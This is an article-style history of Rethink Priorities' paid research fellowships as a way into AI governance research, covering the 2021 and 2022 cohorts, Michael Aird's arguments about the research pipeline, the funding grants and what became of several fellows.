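# Rethink Priorities Research Fellowships as a Way into AI Governance Research

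## How the fellowships at Rethink Priorities worked

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a research organisation that studies how donors, charities and governments could do more good, on subjects including farmed animals, global health and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In 2021 it began paying people, most of whom it called fellows, to join its teams for a few months at a time. A fellowship let someone with little experience find out whether they were good at research and wanted to continue with it, and it let RP assess people it might later hire. From early 2022 RP offered some of these places in AI governance, the field concerned with the laws, policies, company practices and international agreements that steer how people build and use AI.

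Most of the early money and people at Rethink Priorities (RP) came from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. In a public question-and-answer session in November 2021, RP staff guessed that 2 to 5 per cent of that year's funding had come from outside EA, and one of them wrote that almost all hires came from within it. Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis had started RP in 2018 as a six-month experiment, with $12,500 of their own money. When the team first grew in 2019, it concentrated on animal welfare (Rethink Priorities, 2022). RP had 16 staff in 2020 and 28 in 2021.

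RP took up AI governance during that growth, when what it called key stakeholders in the movement asked it to build a team for the subject. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, had been supporting RP's work on AI governance since July 2021. That November, Rethink Priorities (2021) set out a plan for permanent researchers and "rotating fellows" to carry out AI governance projects on the foundation's behalf, so the team's design included temporary places from the start. The new AI Governance and Strategy (AIGS) team was part of RP's Longtermism department, named after the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The team began to form around the last quarter of 2021, too late for the first group of fellows.

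### Ways into the field in 2021

People who wanted to try this sort of research in the summer of 2021 had few places to apply. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did not open its *Summer Research Fellowship* that year. The fellowship had given people six weeks to lead their own project with a more experienced researcher as mentor. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI, 2021) partly filled the gap by opening its ten-week virtual internship, limited to Stanford students in 2020, to applicants from anywhere in the world. FHI staff helped to run it. The organisers said they were publicising the internship because junior researchers had few other openings that summer in work on the long-term future or on threats to humanity's survival.

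The Center on Long-Term Risk offered another route, a three-month summer fellowship for people studying how to reduce suffering in the long-term future (*Work with us (2021)*). All of these schemes covered much more than AI policy. The three-month fellowship at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, was a closer match. Early-career people carried out a project in that field and met others working in it. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2022 Wrap Up* (2022) describes summer and winter rounds.

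### The first cohort

For its own first programme, Rethink Priorities received nearly 665 applications and took 11 people, nine as Visiting Fellows and two as Interns, between June and September 2021. That is about one place for every 60 applications. Each person's odds may have been slightly better, since some may have applied for more than one place, as people did in a hiring round the following year, when Rethink Priorities (2022) counted 2,172 applications from 1,636 people. Even so, the programme was hard to get into for one aimed partly at beginners.

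The 11 fellows were spread across farmed and wild animal welfare, surveys and research on the EA movement, longtermism, and operations research. Rethink Priorities did not yet have an AI governance department, so the Longtermism team was the closest fit for anyone interested in the subject. At least two of the Visiting Fellows spent their summer on that team. Lizka described the experience in *Reflection on my time as a Visiting Fellow at Rethink Priorities*, and a second fellow from the team added a reply.

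RP chose fellows largely through skills assessments, which staff marked without knowing whose they were. Staff said that formal degrees mattered little to them if a candidate could do the work. Linch Zhang, a researcher on the Longtermism team, recalled wanting a biosecurity fellow that summer to help RP start work in a field where it had no experts. Zhang asked promising people to apply, and researchers at FHI agreed to be co-advisers. Some of the test questions should also have been easier for candidates with a background in biology. But the strongest candidates had neither that background nor much interest in biosecurity, so the plan lapsed. RP evidently put general research ability ahead of filling a particular slot, which favoured strong applicants from outside a field over specialists who tested poorly.

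Fellows worked on internal projects, and some published their results on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They had the same kinds of benefits as other staff, including unlimited time off, flexible hours and professional development. When they asked for more chances to exchange knowledge, RP organised seven workshops and presentations. Each fellow also took up a lot of a manager's time. In the November 2021 session, staff advised other organisations that a manager should draft a work plan before the fellow starts, with a second plan in case, for example, data arrive late. The manager should then hold regular meetings, give feedback and help remote fellows feel included. Employing fellows also involved a lot of paperwork, because RP hired across borders through an international employment company that acted as the legal employer in each country.

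RP had two goals for the fellowships. One was to find talented people and make them stronger candidates for research and operations jobs in effective altruism, by letting them test their fit, advising them on careers and introducing them to others in the movement. The other was to give RP's own staff practice in managing.

Abraham Rowe, then chief operating officer, said in the same session that a lack of managers was probably RP's biggest staffing constraint on growth, and that RP had worked on the problem over the summer partly by running "a huge internship program". A colleague, who admitted to partly guessing, recalled that management practice was one of the main reasons for the programme. Rowe added that RP had "doubled in size for 3 months", which had put useful strain on its hiring and administration. Eleven participants could not have doubled an organisation that had 16 staff in 2020,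 so Rowe was presumably also counting that year's permanent hires.

### Places on the AI governance team

RP first advertised a fellowship on the AIGS team in October 2021, when Zhang announced it in *Work with me researching longtermist topics at Rethink Priorities!* (2021). The post also listed vacancies for a researcher on the same team and for a researcher and a senior research manager in longtermism. Applications for all four positions were due by 24 October, and the first stage took at most two hours. To keep the process fair, Zhang refused to discuss the job with possible candidates in private calls and answered questions publicly on the forum.

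Zhang's post listed advantages of joining, including good mentorship, work that bore on real decisions, and very little bureaucracy. It also listed drawbacks, including less freedom to choose one's own topics than in academia, little interest in publishing papers, and no senior longtermist researchers. The Longtermism department had only three people at the start of 2022, so the first AIGS fellows would have trained under colleagues who were themselves fairly new to the subject.

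RP scheduled this first AI governance fellowship for January to March 2022, which is summer in the southern hemisphere. Its staff had not yet decided whether to run another in the northern summer. They were also considering permanent assistant posts, alongside or instead of fellowships, and RP wrote in its plan for 2022 that it might cut the number of fellows.

In spring 2022, Rethink Priorities (2022) advertised fellowships and assistant posts on its AI Governance and Strategy (AIGS), General Longtermism and Animal Welfare teams, as well as assistant posts in global health. Applications closed on 17 April. RP said it was putting unusual effort into early-career researchers because effective altruism was short of them.

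The AIGS fellowship was fully remote and lasted three to five months. RP could hire in most countries, and most of the posts were open to anyone who could work more than 20 hours a week. Staff set their own schedules and could spend up to a tenth of their time on professional development or their own projects. The fellowship was meant for people early in their careers who wanted to see whether AI governance research suited them, and for researchers from other fields who were considering moving into it. RP described its lists of desirable qualities as mostly "nice-to-haves" and urged people who did not match them to apply anyway.

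The advert used three job titles that are easy to confuse. A research assistant held a permanent post and supported other people's projects, such as by reviewing literature or summarising findings, with some room on certain teams to pursue their own interests. A researcher conducted and led projects, and could be at any career stage. An AIGS fellow did the same work as a researcher, leading projects or collaborating on them, but only for a few months and also to test and build their fit for the work. The balance varied between teams. The advert described the Animal Welfare fellowship as a time to build research skills alongside experienced colleagues, and didn't mention leading projects.

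Fellows were nonetheless paid as assistants. The advert offered both roles $63,000 to $67,000, against $72,000 to $115,000 for the researcher posts then open on other teams. It did not say what period the fellows' figure covered, but the rate was almost certainly annual, since it matched the permanent assistants' range and a year earlier Rethink Priorities (2021) had quoted a similar sum, $57,000 to $63,000 "annually", for a full-time project and hiring manager. In a later advert, Rethink Priorities explained that it based the salary on a 40-hour week and would reduce it in proportion for shorter hours.

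On that reading, a full-time fellow earned $15,750 to $16,750 before tax in three months, a quarter of the annual figure, and about $26,250 to $27,900 in five. A fellow working 20 hours a week would have earned roughly $7,900 to $8,400 in three months. Part-time fellows could combine the work with study or another job, and probably needed to.

### The 2022 cohort and after

Thirteen fellows joined RP in 2022, two more than the whole intake of the previous summer. Rethink Priorities (2022) described the programme's aims in nearly the same terms as before: to help fellows "test, build, and demonstrate their fit for further work", and to help permanent staff become better managers of people. The word "demonstrate" adds to the 2021 version, since a fellow who has finished a project has work to show the next employer, at RP or elsewhere.

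RP did not publish a breakdown of the 13 by team, so the number who worked on AI governance is uncertain, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. By November 2022 the AIGS team had grown to 12 people, including fellows and contractors. RP named four permanent hires to the team that year. Michael Aird, who was already on the staff and later co-led the team, brings the total to five, which leaves about seven fellows and contractors. Because this estimate is based on the team in November, it misses anyone who had come in January and left by then.

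In mid-2022, Abi Olvera was compiling a database of AI policies that the US government might feasibly adopt, Ben Cottier was studying how quickly and by what routes AI technologies spread, and Max Räuker was preparing a survey of AI risk specialists on what the field should aim for in the medium term. None of the three appears among the year's permanent hires, but RP did not mark which members of the team were fellows. It later described Olvera as a former "Policy Fellow", a title that was not in the spring advert.

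For 2023 RP again planned a mix of permanent researchers and rotating fellows on AI governance, and it said it might offer more fellowships across the organisation. Its accounts from the period do not confirm that any fellows joined the AIGS team that year. The team had 11 staff in June, according to Aird's *RP's AI Governance and Strategy team* (2023), and those whose job titles Aird gave were researchers, research assistants and a research manager. Olvera was by then a contractor. Aird hoped to begin hiring for several parts of the team in September or October but did not mention fellowships. By the end of the year RP had turned the team into a separate think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

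## The case for paid fellowships made by Michael Aird and by a funder

Michael Aird, who worked at RP as a researcher and later co-led the AIGS team, persistently advocated for its fellowships. He had a background in psychology and teaching, and had done research for Convergence Analysis and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations concerned with the long-term future (Rethink Priorities' *Senior Research Manager Michael Aird on Hear This Idea*). He had been a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

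Aird called such schemes "research training programs". *Quick notes on what I mean by "research training programs"* (2021) defines them as programmes meant to help people test their fit for research and get better at it, often called internships or summer fellowships. He also compiled a list of them. The EA Forum's reference entry, *Research training programs* (2022), uses the same definition and gives both documents as further reading.

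Michael Aird published *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum* (2021) after advising more than 30 people in calls, mostly at EA conferences. It lists training programmes alphabetically to avoid picking favourites. By June 2022 he estimated that he had advised more than 200 people. *Interested in EA/longtermist research careers?* (2022) suggests that it may often be best to apply for jobs and training programmes and keep independent research as a backup, because people who work entirely alone are often unhappier and learn more slowly. Aird also recommended his nearly four-hour interview on the podcast *Hear This Idea*, in which he had tried to cover all the advice that people interested in these careers usually wanted, including how to start looking for research jobs.

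Parts of that post came from a collection that Aird and some colleagues had written for people RP had rejected. In *Some resources I think might be useful to the kinds of people* who apply to RP, he directed applicants who had got far in the process to GovAI's fellowships. He was just as keen for people to apply to RP. In a comment on *Work with me researching longtermist topics at Rethink Priorities!*, someone who had worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, almost certainly Aird, argued that anyone who thought a half-hour call about the job was worthwhile should apply instead, because they would learn something from the process itself.

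### Why good candidates go to waste

Aird set out his reasoning in a series of EA Forum posts in May 2021. He began the first, *Improving the EA-aligned research pipeline*, by saying that many people wanted to do research of the kind EA values and had the ability or could develop it, that there were plenty of important questions, and that funders were willing to pay. Yet at any given time, many of these people were not doing such research, many of the questions were not being studied, and much of the money was unspent.

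In *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* (2021), Aird argued that organisations and funders would take on more researchers if they could trust them to do good work without much training or vetting (judging whether someone is good enough to hire or fund). Beginners have little to show, so they take a lot of effort to vet, and then to train and manage. As a result, some people who would make good researchers get rejected, and others never apply. People who would do better in another career can't easily find that out, so they keep applying, which takes up their own time and that of whoever assesses them.

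Aird thought more people should try doing research on their own, even if only for ten hours on a blog post. But some could not afford to cut their paid hours. Others chose unimportant questions, lost motivation without a mentor, or had no clear idea who would use the results. Even impressive work might not lead to a job, because an organisation that admired it could lack the money or managers to hire its author. A paid fellowship addresses most of these problems, since the fellow gets a salary and a supervisor, and the employer sees months of work before deciding whether to offer a permanent post.

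The best evidence Aird offered for wasted talent was RP's own first round of applications. At the second stage, staff rejected many people who seemed potentially quite promising. At the third, they rejected some people they were fairly confident they would have been happy to hire with somewhat more money and management capacity. It is less certain that the rejected applicants would have become good researchers, and some may have found another way into the field. The round also shows that a fellowship requires vetting before it can provide any, because RP had to sort through hundreds of applications to choose its fellows.

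One reader disputed the claim that vetting was scarce, quoting Denise Melchin, a manager of a fund for projects that support the EA movement. Melchin had written that the real shortage in that area was mentoring and outreach, and that the fund received only about 12 applications a round. Aird accepted the point for that kind of project but replied that others in the same discussion, including Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, had at least partly agreed that vetting was a constraint.

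Later that year Aird was a guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that build up the movement. In *May-August 2021*, a grant report that lists Aird as an author, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) wrote that the managers were short of time but did not think EA was "primarily vetting constrained". They thought good project ideas and people to lead them were scarcer than vetting capacity. Excluding withdrawn applications and those dismissed at first sight, they had approved 71 per cent, a far higher share than RP could accept. The gap is easier to understand if vetting is only a small part of the problem. A funder has to decide and send money, whereas an employer also has to find someone to manage the new person for months. Aird's argument is therefore stronger on mentoring and management than on vetting.

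Otherwise, he relied mainly on his own experience and conversations. He had done about 11 months of full-time research at EA organisations and about six in academia, and he warned that this probably skewed his suggestions towards non-academic and longtermist work. He had not interviewed or surveyed the people concerned, which he called a weakness of the series.

### What to expand first

Two weeks after describing the problem, Aird ranked 19 possible remedies in *Intervention options for improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021), very roughly by how important, tractable and neglected he thought each was. He put founding, enlarging or improving research organisations first. Training programmes came second and grantmaking capacity third. Better vetting was eleventh, increasing the number of aspiring researchers seventeenth, and increasing the money available for research eighteenth.

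Aird thought research organisations and fellowships might be complementary goods, meaning that having more of one makes the other more useful. RP was trying to expand both at once. More organisations mean more permanent jobs for people who finish a fellowship, and more fellowships give the organisations more trained and vetted candidates. So a fellowship is worth less in a field with few jobs, where it mostly delays the point at which people are turned down for permanent work.

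He ranked new entrants low because he thought the field had a greater shortage of people with particular skills, and of capacity to train, vet and use beginners. More entrants would still give employers a better choice of candidates. But the entrants would give up other uses of their time, and people repeatedly turned down for jobs or grants might sour on EA as a whole. A popular fellowship also runs that risk, since it has to reject most applicants.

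Aird had thought a great deal about the subject, but he offered his ranking, which put training programmes second, only as an opinion. He called it quick, doubted how far anyone should trust it, and had gathered no systematic data, though he sketched a way to compare former trainees with similar people. He also acknowledged that some of the remedies might be useless or harmful.

Aird also had a stake in the answer. In a comment under the post, he said that his interest in the research pipeline was a key reason he chose RP over other appealing job offers, partly because RP seemed good at growing. He had since spent substantial time on its first internship programme, mentored for other programmes, and set up an online workspace where their organisers could share advice. By this account he held the belief before he took the job, which makes it less likely that he was just promoting his employer.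 He could still have been biased, since by May 2021 he was recommending a type of programme that he was helping to run.

### Objections from other researchers

Buck Shlegeris, a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, answered Aird's list point by point, and Aird posted the full reply under his own post. Shlegeris favoured training programmes but thought one of the biggest obstacles was finding people willing to mentor. He proposed that working researchers spend an hour or two a week mentoring projects they found interesting themselves, so that they would care about the results and be less tempted to let the work drift than someone mentoring only as a favour.

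Shlegeris was less worried about vetting. Assessing a grant to a researcher who already had a mentor took about two hours, including a conversation with each. Mentoring the same researcher for four months, at an hour or two a week, would take roughly 17 to 35 hours. Judging by these estimates, which came from one manager, a new fellowship would probably relieve the shortage only if it brought in mentors who would not otherwise have been teaching anyone.

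The two disagreed most about new entrants. Shlegeris thought the number of extremely promising junior researchers was "totally a bottleneck", having twice met undergraduates at EA conferences who seemed worth hiring at once. Shlegeris would happily have spent ten hours a week managing three more people like that. Shlegeris agreed that mentoring was the tighter limit for very able but less exceptional people. Shlegeris wanted many of them to learn a specific skill first, such as programming or reviewing biology papers, so they had something to offer a senior researcher.

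Neither Aird nor Shlegeris had data on whether good candidates or mentors are scarcer, but the answer affects how one judges a fellowship. If exceptional people are rare and easy to mentor, much of a programme's value lies in finding them, so a large applicant pool helps. If there are many good candidates and few mentors, the value lies mostly in the supervision. RP's first round fits Aird's view better, because its staff found more people they wanted than they had places for. However, they were not looking only for the sort of person Shlegeris had in mind.

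Aird mentioned free or cheap accommodation as a way to make testing one's fit less expensive. Shlegeris feared that this would attract less promising people, since the most promising could more easily get money elsewhere, and that some would spend years slowly giving up. He thought it would be better for them to get funding, try very hard for a while and, if it went badly, make "a clean break". A fellowship with a salary and an end date comes close to that, although neither man was discussing RP's programme at this point.

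Linch Zhang, Aird's colleague at RP, noticed that the list omitted the option of persuading established researchers to take up EA's questions. Aird agreed that he had not emphasized this enough and suggested Allan Dafoe as a possible example, since Dafoe's seniority had helped him play a key role in GovAI. Another commenter objected that Dafoe had cared about such questions before encountering EA. If senior people can be persuaded at all, a few of them might do more for AI governance than many beginners, and they could then mentor the beginners.

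Aird also made a case for training outside EA, which he had ranked fifth. In *Improving EAs' use of non-EA options for research training* (September 2021), he noted that outside programmes might provide more widely recognised credentials and would take less of senior EA researchers' time. For someone seeking a government job in AI policy, a well-known credential could matter more than a summer at RP.

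### The grants of 2021

By the time Aird published his series, the EA Infrastructure Fund had paid for much of RP's first programme. It gave RP $248,300 in April 2021, according to the fund's *May 2021* (2021). Roughly half was for nine research interns, some of them part-time, equivalent to seven full-time posts. The rest was for surveys and similar research on the EA movement.

Half of the grant is about $124,000, or roughly $13,800 per intern and $17,700 per full-time post. At RP's 2022 rates, a full-time fellow would have earned about $16,000 over three months, so the grant probably covered pay and a little more. It probably did not cover managers' time, which may have been worth more than the interns' pay if Shlegeris was right that such time was scarce.

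That summer, the fund also gave $50,450 to support an eight-week fellowship in Cambridge on threats to humanity's survival. Ten fellows took part, so the grant came to about $5,000 per fellow, or around $630 a week. That is less than half the weekly cost of a full-time place at RP, if RP's fellowship lasted three months. The comparison is rough because the grants may have covered different expenses.

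The fund gave RP a further $14,228 later in 2021 for hiring interns and visiting fellows. At the earlier rate, this would have paid for about one more person. RP ended up taking 11 people instead of nine, but the fund did not explain the extra cost.

Aird was a guest manager when the fund reported this second grant, which raises the question of whether he helped to decide it. Daniel and colleagues listed it among the applications that another manager, Michelle Hutchinson, evaluated. Aird wrote that he had not voted on a grant to the forecasting company Metaculus because he was working with the company on a project, but there is no similar statement about RP, his employer. According to an undated EA Funds help page, *Will the EA Infrastructure Fund make grants to Effective Ventures Foundation*, the fund required managers to stand aside when they were closely associated with an applicant. Aird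 probably stood aside here, but the fund did not say. The first, much larger grant came from a committee he did not belong to.

Hutchinson had also written the fund's reasons for that first grant, which resemble Aird's: more empirical research on how to do good would be useful, and few mentors could teach people to do such research. The fund was also impressed that RP had grown while steadily producing good work. Hutchinson cited the career of one person who had trained at RP, evidence that Aird's posts lack.

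Luisa Rodriguez began full-time EA research at RP. She then became a research assistant to the philosopher William MacAskill for a book on longtermism, and was planning to join the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as a researcher. She thought she would probably not have become a full-time EA researcher without the opportunity at RP. Her opinion is relevant because the value of the opportunity depends on what would have happened without it, and she was well placed to judge that. But she is only one example, and the fund had reason to pick a success. She also trained at RP before the 2021 programme existed, so her case is better evidence about working there than about what someone can learn in three months.

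Hutchinson's main reservation was that RP had too few people with significant experience of this type of research, although several had many years of experience in other kinds. Hutchinson was partly reassured because senior staff readily commented on research across the organisation and RP intended to find outside mentors for the interns. These were reasonable grounds for a first grant, though the outside mentoring was only a plan. The shortage of experience was also a bigger problem for AI governance than for RP's older subjects, since RP still had no senior longtermist researchers when it advertised the first AIGS fellowship six months later.

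## What became of the fellows

### The 2021 exit surveys

Michelle Hutchinson worried that too few staff at Rethink Priorities (RP) had much experience of the research they would be teaching in its first programme. At the end of the summer of 2021, RP sent exit surveys to the 11 fellows and interns and to their managers, and later published a summary of the answers.

The fellows' experience was positive overall. Several said they now knew what it was like to work on a particular problem, understood EA's ideas and community better, and had a clearer view of which skills to build and which organisations might suit them. Several also felt more confident about whether to start or continue a career in research. That could include fellows who had decided against it, and a well-founded decision of that kind is also a good result for a programme meant to test fit. RP did not say how many fellows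 had made that decision.

During the summer, fellows asked for regular check-ins, a better introduction to the organisation and smoother administration. In the exit survey, they asked for more social events, more contact between teams, and more help meeting people outside RP and talking about careers. The request for outside contacts is the most awkward for RP, since widening fellows' networks was one of its stated aims.

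Most managers also found the experience rewarding. They asked for training and written guidelines, and suggested that staff consider how much supervision they could offer before agreeing to host a fellow. This fits Aird's view that mentoring was scarce. The managers also wanted RP to define the programme's goals and decide how much weight to give each. RP's two goals could conflict, because a beginner probably learns most from an experienced manager, but RP was running the programme partly so that inexperienced managers could learn.

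RP did not publish scores or the number of people who answered. With 11 participants, "several" might mean three or eight. Fellows also had a reason to soften their criticism, since RP might later hire them or write them a reference.

FHI's organisers published much more about their summer 2020 fellowship, which was also remote. About 13 of its 27 fellows worked on AI governance. The organisers asked fellows to compare the fellowship with what they would have done otherwise, and the average answer was 8.6 out of 10. All but one, who gave it a 5, considered it better than their alternative. Eight would have liked a mentor who knew more about their subject, but most of the eight still rated their own mentor very highly. The organisers concluded that subject expertise was useful but not essential, which makes Hutchinson's reservation seem a little less serious. They also admitted that they had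 not deliberately sought criticism, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

### Two accounts by fellows

Lizka Vaintrob had just finished a degree in mathematics and comparative literature when she joined the Longtermism team as a Visiting Fellow. In *Reflection on my time as a Visiting Fellow at Rethink Priorities this summer* (2021), she wrote that she had done some undergraduate mathematics research and a lot of teaching, but had little work experience outside universities.

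She was most surprised by how her manager, Linch Zhang, kept her on track. At university she had put off large assignments because they were hard to break down, and had become very good at drafting 15 pages overnight. Zhang helped her divide each project into small steps, such as reading about a topic for three hours, writing to a particular person, or sharing a rough list of ideas for comment, and they set a deadline for each. If she fell behind, they worked out what was holding her up and changed the plan. She believed RP's managers had taken a management course. She couldn't tell how much it had helped, but they seemed well prepared.

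Vaintrob also started with about ten friends in EA, all from university, and ended with about 25 people she could ask for help. She published her first post on the EA Forum and became interested in forecasting and economics. But she had trouble with her computer and internet connection, sometimes fell behind and felt stressed, and came to dread a few tasks. She also had too much freedom and spent a long time choosing topics. Her reading on subjects such as war between great powers taught her a lot but produced nothing she could publish. She thought that if she did the summer again, she might finish work faster, try harder to meet people and organise her days differently.

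A second fellow from the team, Tom, also replied. Tom had worked on AI governance among other areas, so this account is more directly relevant. Tom had just completed a degree in philosophy, politics and economics and had very little research experience. Over the summer, Tom learned how to approach experts, how to give and receive feedback, and how to make clear to readers what a conclusion rests on. Tom said RP had helped substantially with understanding these skills and had begun to help with applying them by habit. A few months is probably too short for much more than that.

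Tom found remote work "super challenging" and had underestimated how much it would matter. Tom also felt out of place among such able colleagues, especially at first, and was sometimes overwhelmed, partly for personal reasons. Tom's manager, Michael (almost certainly Aird), was understanding about this. Tom advised future fellows to arrange to work alongside other people, or even to move to a city where RP had staff. This advice still applied the following year, when RP's AI governance fellowship was fully remote.

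Only two of the nine Visiting Fellows wrote these accounts, and both were recent graduates on the same team. They chose to write, and a fellow who had a bad summer would have had little reason to say so publicly in a small movement where RP was a likely employer. RP was hiring when Vaintrob posted, and she linked to its vacancies. She said that nobody had pressed her to write, though Zhang and others knew she was doing so, and she warned readers that the post was one-sided. She added that the job might have turned her into someone who liked that kind of job. Tom had not spoken to anyone at RP before replying.

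The criticisms are easier to trust than the praise, because the writers had nothing to gain from them and the two accounts largely agree. The criticisms also led to discussion of practical changes. One RP employee replied that the organisation paid up to $2,000 towards staff computers, but conceded that this might not suit people who stayed only a few months. Another suggestion was to send every intern a laptop and a good headset at the start.

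FHI's figures give some idea of how common Tom's difficulties may have been. Fifteen of its 27 fellows reported some mental health trouble that summer, and the organisers judged three cases significant. Four fellows thought the programme had contributed, two of them because their goals were open-ended and they did not know what would count as success. Thirteen said it had supported them, usually through one-to-one conversations. The pandemic makes it hard to know what the figures would have been in a normal year.

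### Ben Cottier's path from RP to Epoch

Ben Cottier's career is the clearest example of a fellowship on RP's AI governance team (AIGS) leading to a lasting job in a related field. He had a master's degree in AI from the University of Edinburgh and had worked as a software engineer. His EA Forum profile, *Ben Cottier*, lists him as a former Research Fellow on the AIGS team.

At RP, mostly during the fellowship, Cottier studied how AI technology spreads from the organisation that develops it to other companies, states and individuals. It can spread through publication, copying by competitors, leaks and theft. This matters for policy because a rule that binds only the first developer does little if many others can soon build the same thing. His *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) examines GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, and eight similar language models.

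By Cottier's count, it took seven months for another developer to produce a better model than GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher. It took 23 months for anyone to release an equally good model that others could download, Meta's OPT-175B. According to Rethink Priorities' summary, OPT-175B was also the first successful deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3. The later developers had better equipment. Cottier estimated that the chips used to train OPT-175B could be up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used. His best guess was that knowing GPT-3 existed had sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months.

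When a reader asked how much the study depended on its use of GPT-3 as the reference point, Cottier guessed that the probabilities he gave for his broader claims would shift by 20 percentage points on average if his cases did not generalise as he had assumed. He later withdrew part of one finding. He had estimated that even running a model on a very large scale would probably cost about a fifth as much as developing it. After reading better sources, he concluded that companies use far more computing power to run the most successful models than to develop them. He added a note to the original post and explained that he still thought policy should concentrate on development, because a developer must pay for most of the training up front but can expand use of the model gradually.

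The study was substantial for someone on a temporary post, and it was close to what he did next. Cottier posted the last part on LessWrong, a discussion site, on 16 January 2023. On 1 February he posted an analysis of the cost of training AI systems for Epoch, a research group that studies how AI is developing. He had probably moved there before all his RP findings were out. He is now a senior researcher at Epoch and leads its work on AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's page *Ben Cottier*. The same page lists the spread of AI capabilities, the subject of his fellowship, among his interests. In November 2026 he published a report on a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which he estimated to have 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre.

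RP's connections may have helped. In 2022, Rethink Priorities became Epoch's fiscal sponsor, giving the new group a legal home and handling its administration, and supported its first hiring round. The AIGS team also advised Epoch. It is unclear whether Cottier applied in that round, but his team knew Epoch well just as Epoch was starting to recruit. A fellow at an organisation without such ties might have done equally good research and had a harder time finding somewhere to continue it. But a software engineer with a degree in AI was a plausible candidate for Epoch even without a fellowship.

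### Who stayed in AI governance

Abi Olvera's Policy Fellowship led to further paid work with RP, though not to a permanent post. In June 2023 Olvera was a contractor and affiliate of the AIGS team, and was still developing the database of possible US AI policies that had been under way a year earlier.

Max Räuker and Joe O'Brien moved into AI governance from another RP team. According to Zhang's *What Rethink Priorities General Longtermism team did in 2022* (2022), Räuker became a Research Fellow on the General Longtermism team in February 2022. In April he studied how people come to work on AI safety and identified two ideas for recruiting more of them that seemed worth piloting. He left in May to work on AI governance, and nobody took up the pilots. He then worked on the survey of AI risk specialists that he and Aird published in 2023.

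O'Brien joined the same team as a Research Fellow in September 2022. Fellows there spent about ten hours studying each possible new project, and often followed this with a longer investigation. By June 2023 he was a research assistant on the AIGS team, helping to write safety recommendations for leading AI companies. He later became a researcher at the team's successor, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). According to IAPS's *Joe O’Brien*, he had also held a winter fellowship at GovAI, so not all of his training came from RP.

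O'Brien is the only one of the 11 people on the AIGS team in June 2023 who had certainly been an RP fellow. Aird had joined RP as a researcher. Rethink Priorities published short biographies of four others when it hired them in 2022: Ashwin Acharya, Shaun Ee, Erich Grunewald and Zoe Williams. None of the biographies mentions an RP fellowship. This is fairly good evidence that the four hadn't been fellows, because in the same list RP noted that Hannah McKay, a new research assistant in animal welfare, had previously been a Research Fellow there. IAPS's *Onni Aarne* and IAPS's *Oliver Guest* also mention no RP fellowship, but they are only a few lines long and could easily have left one out. It is uncertain how five of the 11, including Aarne and Guest, joined the team.

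So unless all five had been fellows, most of the team had arrived by other routes. Acharya had worked at a research centre on technology and security, and before that at FHI. Ee had coordinated cyber policy for Singapore's government. Grunewald had been a programmer, most recently for a hedge fund, and joined directly as a permanent research assistant. People who could get an assistant post earned the same as fellows, with more job security, while they learned the subject.

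### Whether the fellowships made the difference

After the first cohort, Rethink Priorities (RP) said that several former fellows had been offered new positions at EA organisations, while others had returned to university. In reporting on its 13 fellows of 2022, it wrote that "typically, many go on to high-impact jobs" at RP or elsewhere in EA. It did not say how many fellows did so in either case, or what made a job high-impact.

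The known careers are consistent with the claim. Cottier, Räuker, O'Brien, McKay and Olvera all went on to relevant work. If all five belonged to the 2022 intake, at least 38 per cent of that intake did so. The true figure may be much higher, because people who took jobs in government or at less public organisations are harder to trace, but so are former fellows who left the field. Zhang's review ends while Jam Kraprayoon and Emma Williamson, who started on the same team and in the same month as O'Brien, were still fellows, so it does not cover what they did next.

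FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major funders of EA, collapsed partway through the fellowships that began in September 2022. Zhang's team had to reconsider its strategy. Money for new EA jobs became scarcer, but interest in AI policy grew rapidly over the following months. Equally good fellows could therefore have had quite different prospects depending on their subject, whatever they had learned at RP.

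Selection is a bigger problem for RP's claim. Fellows in the first programme had outperformed hundreds of other applicants in skills tests, so they were likely to find good jobs even without a summer at RP. As a hypothetical example, suppose that eight of the 11 fellows had gone into research, and that six of the 11 best rejected applicants had done the same. The fellowship would then account for about two of the eight careers, despite an impressive placement rate of 73 per cent. RP was well placed to collect real figures because its blind-marked tests gave comparable scores for people just above and just below the cutoff. But it had so few fellows a year that it would have needed to combine several cohorts before a difference of that size meant much.

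In late 2022, Rethink Priorities said it planned to evaluate in 2023 how well its longtermist teams had served as a talent pipeline. A useful evaluation would need a rule for counting people who learned that research was not for them, since a simple placement rate counts them as failures.

By the end of FHI's 2020 programme, one fellow had found paid research work with their mentor, another had received two grants to continue their research, and a third had become an affiliate of a longtermist organisation. Two had moved away from the idea of a research career. The organisers judged the programme "pretty clearly net positive" but not clearly an outstanding success. They thought the smaller, in-person 2019 programme had produced a higher proportion of obvious successes by the same stage. They expected most of the effects to appear later, so they planned to survey the fellows again after six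 months.

The link between fellowship and staff appears stronger at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where most of the researchers hired over the last four years had been summer fellows. Of the seven former fellows featured on its website, three took full-time research jobs there, two received grants from its fund, and two continued their doctorates. These seven are presumably among the fellows it is proudest of. The share of hires who were fellows also differs from a fellow's chance of being hired. If an organization takes ten fellows and hires two of them, all its new researchers may be former fellows even though it did not hire most of its fellows.

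Still, a fellowship that supplies most of an employer's new researchers is plainly part of how it hires, and RP's fellowship does not appear to have played that role in AI governance. The subjects may explain some of the difference. Few other places train people to study how to reduce suffering in the long-term future, so the Center on Long-Term Risk has to train many of its own candidates. The AIGS team could recruit from governments, think tanks and technology companies, and did so for most of its 2022 hires.

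## The fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

### From team to think tank

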